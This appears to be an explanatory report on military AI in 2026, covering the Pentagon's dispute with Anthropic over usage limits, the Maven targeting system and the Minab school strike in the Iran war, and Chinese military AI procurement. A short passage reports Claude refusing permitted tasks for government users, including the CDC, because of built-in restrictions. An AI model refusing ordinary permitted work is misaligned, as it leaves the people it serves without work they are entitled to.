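The House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would partly reverse the cut. The June text, on the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor, requires the office to have enough deputy directors to supervise its work, all from the Senior Executive Service. The December version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), keeps a section on deputy directors, which now also covers the availability of the annual reports. The bill had not become law as of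 early December.

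## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

The weapons-testing office would not have reviewed Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, but the company's own usage policy ruled out two military uses of its Claude models. From autumn 2025 the Pentagon tried to remove those limits. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon banned the company's products and moved most of its classified AI work to other vendors.

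### The limits and the clause

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Defence and intelligence agencies had already been using Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

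Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a system selects and attacks targets without human oversight. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see what the military asked the model to do, so in practice it relied on the military's promise to follow them.

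In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth told staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks, and by February only the two were left. Senior officials complained that the company had started with 25 pages of restrictions, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

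An "any lawful use" clause changes who can alter the limits on use, though it doesn't make any new use legal. Both sides must agree to drop a limit that is written into a contract. But the government can rewrite its own policies without asking a vendor, and many of its limits on military AI are policies, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. For example, the Biden administration's framework for national security AI prohibited certain uses outright, and EPIC found no comparable prohibitions in NSPM-11.

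### From ultimatum to ban

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger and the second as indispensable.

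Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that he had no statutory basis for that restriction.

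Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights. Hegseth told Amodei that Raytheon does not dictate how the armed forces use its missiles. Anthropic's limits would bind soldiers even though no voter or legislator had approved them, and another company could set limits that reflect very different politics. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not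 intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. By that account, the dispute was about who decides, and the limits were not blocking any particular Pentagon plan.

Its second argument is that a supplier must not be able to make a system fail during a war. Michael said in court that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander under attack could hardly depend on making such a call. An Anthropic executive also questioned Claude's use in a military operation in a comment to a software contractor. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but officials had reason to wonder whether it would object to the next one.

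They also had some evidence that Claude could refuse. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from performing government users' tasks more than once. In 2025, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

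The fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off has much less support. The company gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on a Pentagon network, and the government did not rebut this. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before deploying it. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A vendor could still train its next model to refuse certain tasks, and the tests might miss it. This narrower risk applies to every vendor, although Anthropic had drawn attention to it by naming tasks it objected to.

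### Anthropic's case

Amodei's first argument to the Pentagon was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He based this on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, which mattered more because the Pentagon's own testing was limited. The comparison with Raytheon is also weak on this point, because a missile has one purpose and a specification to test it against, whereas a general-purpose model can be applied to almost any task.

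Second, he argued that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. He wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records that it never had enough analysts to combine. Without any change in the law, a model could turn them into a profile of nearly anyone.

The reliability argument is the better one for a vendor to make, because it rests on something the vendor knows and the customer may not. Whether surveillance law is adequate is a political question that Anthropic has no special standing to settle for the country, though a company needs none to decline a sale. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. His company's lawyer told the judges in Washington that the government could choose not to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according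 to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The lawsuits are therefore about whether the Pentagon could label Anthropic a security risk, since its right to choose another vendor was never in dispute.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two laws to designate the company, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
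|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Early ruling | Ban blocked, 26 March | Request to suspend designation denied, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
| Free-speech claim | Accepted | Rejected |

The courts disagree partly because of the wording of the laws. The California court held that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. In Washington, the Pentagon had to show only a risk that somebody would manipulate the system, not that Anthropic was an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

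The courts disagreed on free speech, however, though they considered much the same events. The California judge concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. She relied on the hostile posts by Trump and Hegseth, Michael's "very close" email, and a four-page risk memo that he finished only after the ban had been announced. The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that officials considered essential. Officials negotiated with Anthropic until the last minute, which makes it hard to believe that fear of sabotage was their only motive. But Anthropic's refusal of the contract term was plainly part of the reason for its exclusion.

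The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

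### Replacing the vendor

A buyer can drop a supplier that sets limits if another offers a similar product and accepts the buyer's terms. The other supplier does not have to be reckless. The result resembles Polborn's model, in which the least restricted technology determines the risk for everyone. Hegseth made the same argument to Amodei when he said the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns.

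OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a message to his staff, Amodei said the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". He was a competitor who had lost the customer that day, so his opinion is poor evidence of how well the layer works. Hegseth's memo required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so the vendors that have joined since January have probably accepted it in some form, though they may still have kept technical safeguards.

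The number of vendors on the Pentagon's most secret networks rose from one to eight on 1 May, and Michael said that month that relying so heavily on a single producer had been a mistake. That is a sensible reason to add suppliers even without a dispute, but having more of them also makes any one supplier's refusal matter less.

The move away from Claude took about as long as the deadline allowed. In August, officials said that nearly 100 percent of the military systems that had used Claude's classified version had switched to other models, and that they had stopped using Anthropic's tools in Maven, the targeting software. On 10 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90 percent of the classified AI workload had moved. The two figures may measure different things. A day later, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD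 poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would follow within weeks.

NSPM-11 extended the pressure to vendors across the national security agencies. It directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, including the ban on vendors being able to disable a system. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads the rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A single refusal might not count as a repeated pattern, so the rule's effect depends largely on how officials apply it.

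A vendor considering a limit now also knows what happened to Anthropic. The company told the court that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers told it they had doubts about working with it. The punishment went well beyond finding another supplier, and the California judge concluded that its purpose was to make an example of the company. The Pentagon says it went further because Claude could still have reached its systems through subcontractors. That could justify keeping Claude out of subcontractors' military work, but not Hegseth's order to end all business with Anthropic.

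Some employees of rival laboratories OpenAI and Google saw the danger to themselves and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Former military leaders filed a separate brief in its support. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

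### Where the Pentagon could not easily do without Anthropic

In mid-July the Air Force told many of its largest contractors to remove all Anthropic products from the software they use for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month it told them to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for now, but warned that the guidance could change again with the litigation. A Pentagon official said the pause was temporary and the ban absolute. The litigation may therefore have prompted the pause as much as the difficulty of removing Claude, which contractors had built into many of their products.

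The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, is a clearer exception. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Senior NSA officials argued that repairing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it. The agency has continued to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In May government lawyers were defending the ban in court while other officials worked out how to adopt the model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

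A vendor that sets limits is therefore easy to replace only when its competitors have something nearly as good. Competitors had such models for analysing reports or writing code, but they apparently had no near equivalent to Mythos for at least some months. A laboratory with a unique model can more easily insist on limits, but it loses that bargaining power when competitors catch up, as they usually do.

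### China or authority

Trump and Hegseth argued almost entirely about who has the authority to decide how the military fights. Trump wrote that the decision belongs to the commander-in-chief, and accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution". Hegseth accused it of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Neither mentioned China when announcing the ban. They also called the company "radical left" and its principles "sanctimonious", which suggests that domestic politics played a part.

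Officials used competition with foreign powers mainly as a reason to keep Anthropic's technology. A former senior official told the New York Times that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". Michael defended dropping Anthropic even though its products seemed to be ahead of China's. The decision to ban one of the country's best laboratories suggests that the lead over China was not the government's top priority.

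The race may still have contributed indirectly. Hegseth introduced the "any lawful use" rule in a memo that presented military AI as a race, and a department that believes it is in a race is less willing to accept a supplier's conditions. The war with Iran, in which US forces used Claude, was a more immediate pressure. The Washington court gave weight to the active conflict when it refused to suspend the designation in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But Hegseth would probably have objected to a vendor's veto even if the US had no Chinese rival, and competition among American laboratories let him act on the objection.

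### What happened to the limits

Anthropic's two limits no longer apply to most of the Pentagon's classified AI work, because the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for it. They may still cover the NSA's use of Mythos, which is among the most sensitive work. Nobody has shown publicly that the Pentagon has since used another model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Evidence of either would be hard to find, since the work is classified and even Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. The Pentagon has clearly removed a contractual safeguard, though its own rules and the law still apply.

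The hurried replacement may have carried a more immediate risk. The Pentagon had to move classified work to new models within about six months, with few people to test them. An official said in August that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, well ahead of Hegseth's 30-day target. The official did not say whether this was a routine update on an office network or a new model doing sensitive work after very little testing.

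## AI in target selection during the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, one day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The US military's targeting software still included one of those models. Planners of the 38-day American air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, relied on the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to combine sensor data and help select and track targets. On the first morning, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US military investigators soon concluded that the missiles were American.

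### From drone video to targeting

Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, founded Project Maven in April 2017. He was a leading advocate of the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to use new technology to counter Chinese and Russian advances in precision weapons. In his founding memo, he argued that the Pentagon needed AI to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", but did not name China. Maven's first task, however, was to analyse drone video for the war against the Islamic State. Drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch, so the military would have had a use for the tool even without a great-power rival.

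Google was an early partner in Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Google had described the work as non-offensive, but Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the project, said in an interview on TechYes that the military meant it for targeting from very early on.

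By 2019 Maven was contributing to strikes. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes one near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, although the detection couldn't show who was inside. The only survivor, Barakat, said that he and his two friends were farm labourers driving home. His friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

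Maven grew from more than 20,000 users in May 2025 to over 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 9 March 2026, nine days after the Minab strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave Maven a permanent place in the Pentagon's budget. The Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform in fiscal 2027.

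### How a target moves through Maven

CSIS drew on public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents to explain the system. The work runs roughly as follows:

1. Maven brings together satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles and put a yellow box around each possible target. Engineers trained them on at least four million labelled images, according to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*. Blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.
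3. A user selects one of the marked objects and proposes it as a target.
4. Analysts check the label and the intelligence behind it, and a human decides whether to strike.
5. Maven ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. A user chooses one and orders the attack.
6. Users watch the result through the same sensors and assess the damage.

Fixed military sites usually come from a target list that Central Command keeps and the United States has compiled over decades, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers check the targets again in the last day or two before a strike. A building on the list can therefore be assigned to a pilot or missile crew without a computer-vision model having proposed it.

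The language model, which was Claude during the air campaign, lets an analyst question all this data in ordinary English. It can summarise intelligence reports, draft possible courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed intelligence official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. These figures are an insider's estimates, not published test results.

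The saving in staff is better documented. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise can measure how quickly a small team produces targets, but a team that size also has far fewer people who might notice a mistake. Palantir's software can shorten the process further. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes trials in which a soldier approved a target on a phone or tablet and passed it on. Parts of the software can be automated so that, after a human approves the target, the system completes the connection from sensor to weapon.

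### 13,000 targets in 38 days

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, put the total for all 38 days at "13,000 targets". Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), which quotes him, calls them 13,000 airstrikes.

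The number of strikes can exceed the number of targets, because a military may hit one target several times. The Washington Post (2026) reported that by 11 March Israel had counted 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, an average of nearly two per target. The American total could therefore refer to either strikes or targets, though its scale is clear.

The United States struck an average of 342 targets a day over the 38 days, or about one every four minutes. On the first day, it struck one every 86 seconds. It had struck 5,500 targets by 11 March, so the average fell from about 460 a day in the first 12 days to about 290 in the remaining 26.

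Officers could have had longer than 86 seconds to review each target, because many people review targets at the same time. The time available per target is roughly the number of teams multiplied by the hours each team works, divided by the number of targets. Ten teams working around the clock could have spent about 14 minutes on each of the first 1,000 targets, and 50 teams could have spent more than an hour. They would have had less time if they also reviewed many proposals that they rejected. For targets chosen in advance, they could have started weeks before the war.

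It is also wrong to count all 13,000 as targets that AI proposed, since Caine said that hundreds of the early ones were preplanned. The Decoder attributes about 1,000 suggestions on the first day to Claude, but that is close to the total number of targets struck that day, which suggests that someone confused the two figures. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* gives Maven's capacity as up to 1,000 proposals an hour, but this figure does not measure its output in Iran. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), US officials did say that Maven helped identify the highest-priority targets and choose weapons for them.

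Officials' accounts of the work are better evidence about review time than these averages. A Bloomberg investigation in September found that Maven helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, called the time for review "exceedingly small" in an interview for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

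### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and its building had once been part of the base. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reported. An image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation in The Business Standard.

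The death toll is disputed. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a local prosecutor's count of 156, including 120 pupils. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157, and a July letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cites reports of at least 175.

In March The New York Times (2026) reported the military's preliminary findings. Officers at Central Command had aimed at the base but created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst had noticed and recorded the changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources added in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform had issued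 warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency".

Bloomberg then reported that the investigators had also found staff cuts and overreliance on AI. On Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the attack.

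The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that the military then needed to look further into failures going back years. Hegseth's advisers told colleagues that the Pentagon would not publish the report before the November elections, and it had not published it by 26 November. Nearly everything known about the report's contents therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to blame the software or another office. Erfan and DeCamp, who relay Bloomberg's findings, also strongly oppose the war or the administration.

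### What part AI played

No public evidence shows that AI chose the school as a target or that Claude had any part in the strike. The building was in a compound that US databases had listed as military for years, so it could have been on the target list before Maven existed. Semafor's sources blamed humans in March for this reason, and the officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought human error was the likely cause.

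The overreliance Bloomberg described came later in the process. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the file on Minab. CNN's report that officials bypassed warnings seems to contradict this, but both accounts can be true if the warnings came from another program or were so common that officials routinely ignored them.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It later added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence and flags errors that human reviewers missed. This shows that the missing check was technically possible, though it isn't an admission of responsibility.

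A slower review might have saved the school. Anyone who spent an hour comparing the file with recent satellite images could have seen a playground, and a web search might have been enough. The original error was the old data, and too few people had the time or the duty to catch it. AI contributed by letting so few staff run such a fast campaign, and apparently by giving some of them the impression that the software was doing the checking. Lawfare also attributes the problem to the Pentagon's practices rather than to the involvement of AI, citing a 2021 strike in Afghanistan in which US forces misidentified their targets and killed ten civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the use of old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

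### Automation bias

People tend to trust a computer's advice too much, even when they have the means to check it. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the computer did not mention it (an error of omission).

In the classic experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students with the aid missed it about 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without one. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, about 65 percent followed it, although the other instruments were accurate and contradicted it.

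The reported failure over Minab resembles an error of omission. Staff apparently assumed the file was in order because Maven gave no warning. Requiring a human to approve every target does little to prevent this kind of error, because the approver sees no warning and has no particular reason to look further.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and found that neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of a human or an AI adviser. People with no experience of AI slightly distrusted it, while those who knew a little about it were the most likely to defer to it. That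 is worrying for a system that has gained about 80,000 users in 16 months. But neither study tested trained officers with lives at stake, so the size of the effect in a real targeting cell is unknown.

Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who once had authority to launch Tomahawk missiles, thinks Maven's users need the kind of training the military gives for weapons, according to Hvylya's summary of Manson's reporting. Operators of older automated weapons spent weeks learning how those systems fail. On 10 March, ten days into the war, the Army announced that it was adding Maven to its courses (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*).

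### The case that Maven makes strikes more precise

Stanley argues that humans and machines both make mistakes and can catch each other's. The software processes data quickly, and a human supplies context and judges whether a strike is lawful. He also says that his office tests its algorithms diligently, though the Pentagon has far fewer independent testers than it had before 2025. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. Before Maven, analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, according to its first director, Drew Cukor. Strikes should become more accurate if analysts use the time they save to check targets, but may not if commanders use it to strike more targets.

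Precision can refer to a missile landing where its crew aimed it or to the crew aiming at the right target. The missiles at Minab seem to have landed where they were aimed. Maven can help with choosing the right target by showing no-strike zones on the same map as the targets, but only if somebody has put the school on the no-strike list.

Shabibi says there is no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That seems right so far, but there is also no good evidence that it has increased harm or made targeting less accurate. A rise in deaths after the military adopted Maven could come from heavier bombing or looser rules. To settle the matter, the Pentagon would have to publish how often it struck the wrong target with Maven and without it.

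Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this error. He cares less about whether a human or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards. Checking would be much harder for a one-person Central Command team. He also said that militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, so companies don't build them.

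Even the military value of the extra speed is uncertain. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November, and Feldstein thought leaders had mistaken the pace of strikes for victory. This casts doubt on Hegseth's claim that "speed wins", at least in this kind of war.

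### Whether the race or the war set the pace

Work had China and Russia in mind when he founded Maven, and Hegseth wanted AI in every part of the military because he thought the US was in a race. But officials did not cite China as a reason for striking 1,000 Iranian targets in a day. Commanders wanted to stun Iran before it could respond, and would have wanted to whatever China was doing. Maven's use rose sharply during the fighting. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that classified use grew 89 percent from one month to the next, and that peak daily use, measured in the units of text that language models process, rose about 45-fold.

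Israel has no significant rivalry with China, but its armed forces also use algorithms to help choose targets. In the first 12 days of the war, they struck about 60 percent as many targets as the much larger American forces. This rough comparison suggests that being at war is reason enough for a country to adopt such tools.

The safeguards also weakened for reasons that had little to do with China. Hegseth cut the civilian-harm staff as part of a campaign for "maximum lethality", and officials reportedly bypassed the warnings about old data to save time in preparing for the war. These changes fit the definition of risky deployment, since the military used Maven on a scale it had never tried and with less review than it had until recently. Harm followed, although the evidence for AI's part in it comes from leaks of an unpublished report.

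The rivalry probably mattered most before the war. Without it, the Pentagon might have kept Maven as a tool for analysing drone video and spent less on turning it into a system for fighting a large, well-armed enemy. A force prepared to find thousands of targets quickly in a war with China could then do so in Iran. The rivalry may also have left fewer analysts to keep the files on Iran up to date. The New York Times reported that China was among the Defense Intelligence Agency's priorities, but no investigator is known to have concluded that this reduced the number of analysts working on Iran.

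The war may in turn speed up the race. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has spread through the Pentagon since the air campaign and replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Chinese planners know much more about Maven's speed than about its mistakes, because they can read that it helped to strike 1,000 targets in a day but don't have access to the full report on Minab.

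## What China's military is buying

Chinese technology companies are trying to match the success of Maven, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, which cites an August 2026 report in the South China Morning Post. Their customer would be the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The PLA advertises thousands of small purchases online, so outsiders know a good deal about the AI it wants. They know much less about what it has received, and very little about how it tests systems before soldiers use them.

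### "Intelligentized" warfare

Chinese leaders describe their military's modernisation as three overlapping stages. In mechanisation, units receive modern ships, aircraft and vehicles. In informatisation, data links and computer networks connect them. In "intelligentisation", AI sorts the large amount of data that results, speeds up decisions and controls some weapons. Xi Jinping set out the sequence in 2020, aiming for a "world-class" military by mid-century.

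PLA doctrine treats modern war as a contest between two systems of sensors, networks, command posts and weapons. One side wins by striking the points that hold the enemy's system together, so that enemy forces can no longer see or coordinate. Chinese planners want AI to find those points and help direct strikes at them before the enemy can react.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the research organisation RAND, reviews more than 100 articles from PLA-affiliated publications between January 2024 and July 2025. Much of this writing concerns the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Two authors from an air defence brigade proposed an "order-dispatch" model, similar to the way a taxi app assigns drivers. Commanders would post a list of targets, and software would compare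 the available weapons, assign the strikes and complete the kill chain "autonomously". Maven also ranks weapons, but a user chooses which one to use.

Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up combat decisions or to make machines fight together, and no evidence of concrete applications. Logistics is further along, and army, navy and air force units all report using AI to manage warehouses. Secrecy may explain part of the difference, since Chinese media cover military logistics in much more depth than weapons.

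### Suppliers from outside the defence industry

China's big state-owned defence companies have struggled to develop this technology, so the PLA has turned to civilian firms and universities. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. CSET analysed 338 of the organisations in detail, and close to three quarters were newer vendors that reported no state ownership, according to Sun (2026) in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, an article in The Diplomat. That is a share of vendors, not of money, so it doesn't show that private firms do most of the work.

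Shanghai Jiao Tong University has close links to the military. In January 2024 its researchers published a study of automated "kill webs" for combat at sea, which would reassign weapons as the battle changed. Six days later the military announced that the university had won a contract to develop the idea, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. Negotiations had presumably begun before the study appeared. The contract was the university's seventh public defence contract for AI since the start of 2023, and the university won seven more by the end of 2024. Magzter reports that the other work included tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones.

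### The Georgetown study of PLA tenders

*China's Military AI Wish List*, by the CSET researchers Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), is the most detailed public account of what the PLA wants. It covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from January 2023 to December 2024, in which PLA units invited companies to bid for work. The researchers used keywords and a language model to select these requests from a larger set, translated them with the same model, and read a large subset themselves. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and left most vehicles, robots and training systems for later studies.

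Many of the requests were for software to help commanders make decisions. Units wanted systems that would predict unrest and political tension abroad from news, social media and business data, or combine reports from different sensors into one picture of a battle. Others wanted help finding targets, often at sea. Several asked for AI that could recognise submarines from sonar data, which would weaken one of the main American advantages in a war over Taiwan. Units also requested algorithms to track satellites.

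One PLA unit requested an "intelligent deepfake system" with a library of video, sound, images and text in at least ten languages, and tools for replacing faces in videos. Another wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA also seems worried about its own people, since units sought software to search phones for signs of gambling, online loans and the use of private networks that get around censorship.

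Probasco and colleagues found that many contractors had only three to six months to finish the work. Most budgets were small, and none of the documents concerned a major weapon. The researchers conclude that the PLA is trying out many cheap prototypes and expects some to fail. Three to six months is fairly normal for a software prototype, though it would be alarmingly quick for a missile. The schedule can't be compared directly with Hegseth's 30-day target, which covers putting a finished commercial model into use.

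The total of 9,000 may also count some purchases more than once, because it includes announcements of planned purchases, requests for price quotations and open tenders. The definition of AI is broad, and the researchers usually counted unclear cases. For instance, a request for an "algorithm" to track a satellite might involve only ordinary orbital mechanics. Other researchers can't easily check these choices, because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

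AI also makes up a small share of the PLA's procurement notices. The PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a 2025 study by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. The Georgetown total for AI averages about 12 a day.

### Three tenders and what became of them

In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. CTech reported that Reuters could not establish whether anyone supplied them. A tender shows that a unit wanted something and was willing to say so in public, but a company must then win the contract, deliver a product that works, and persuade the unit to keep using it. Outsiders can rarely see what happens after the award.

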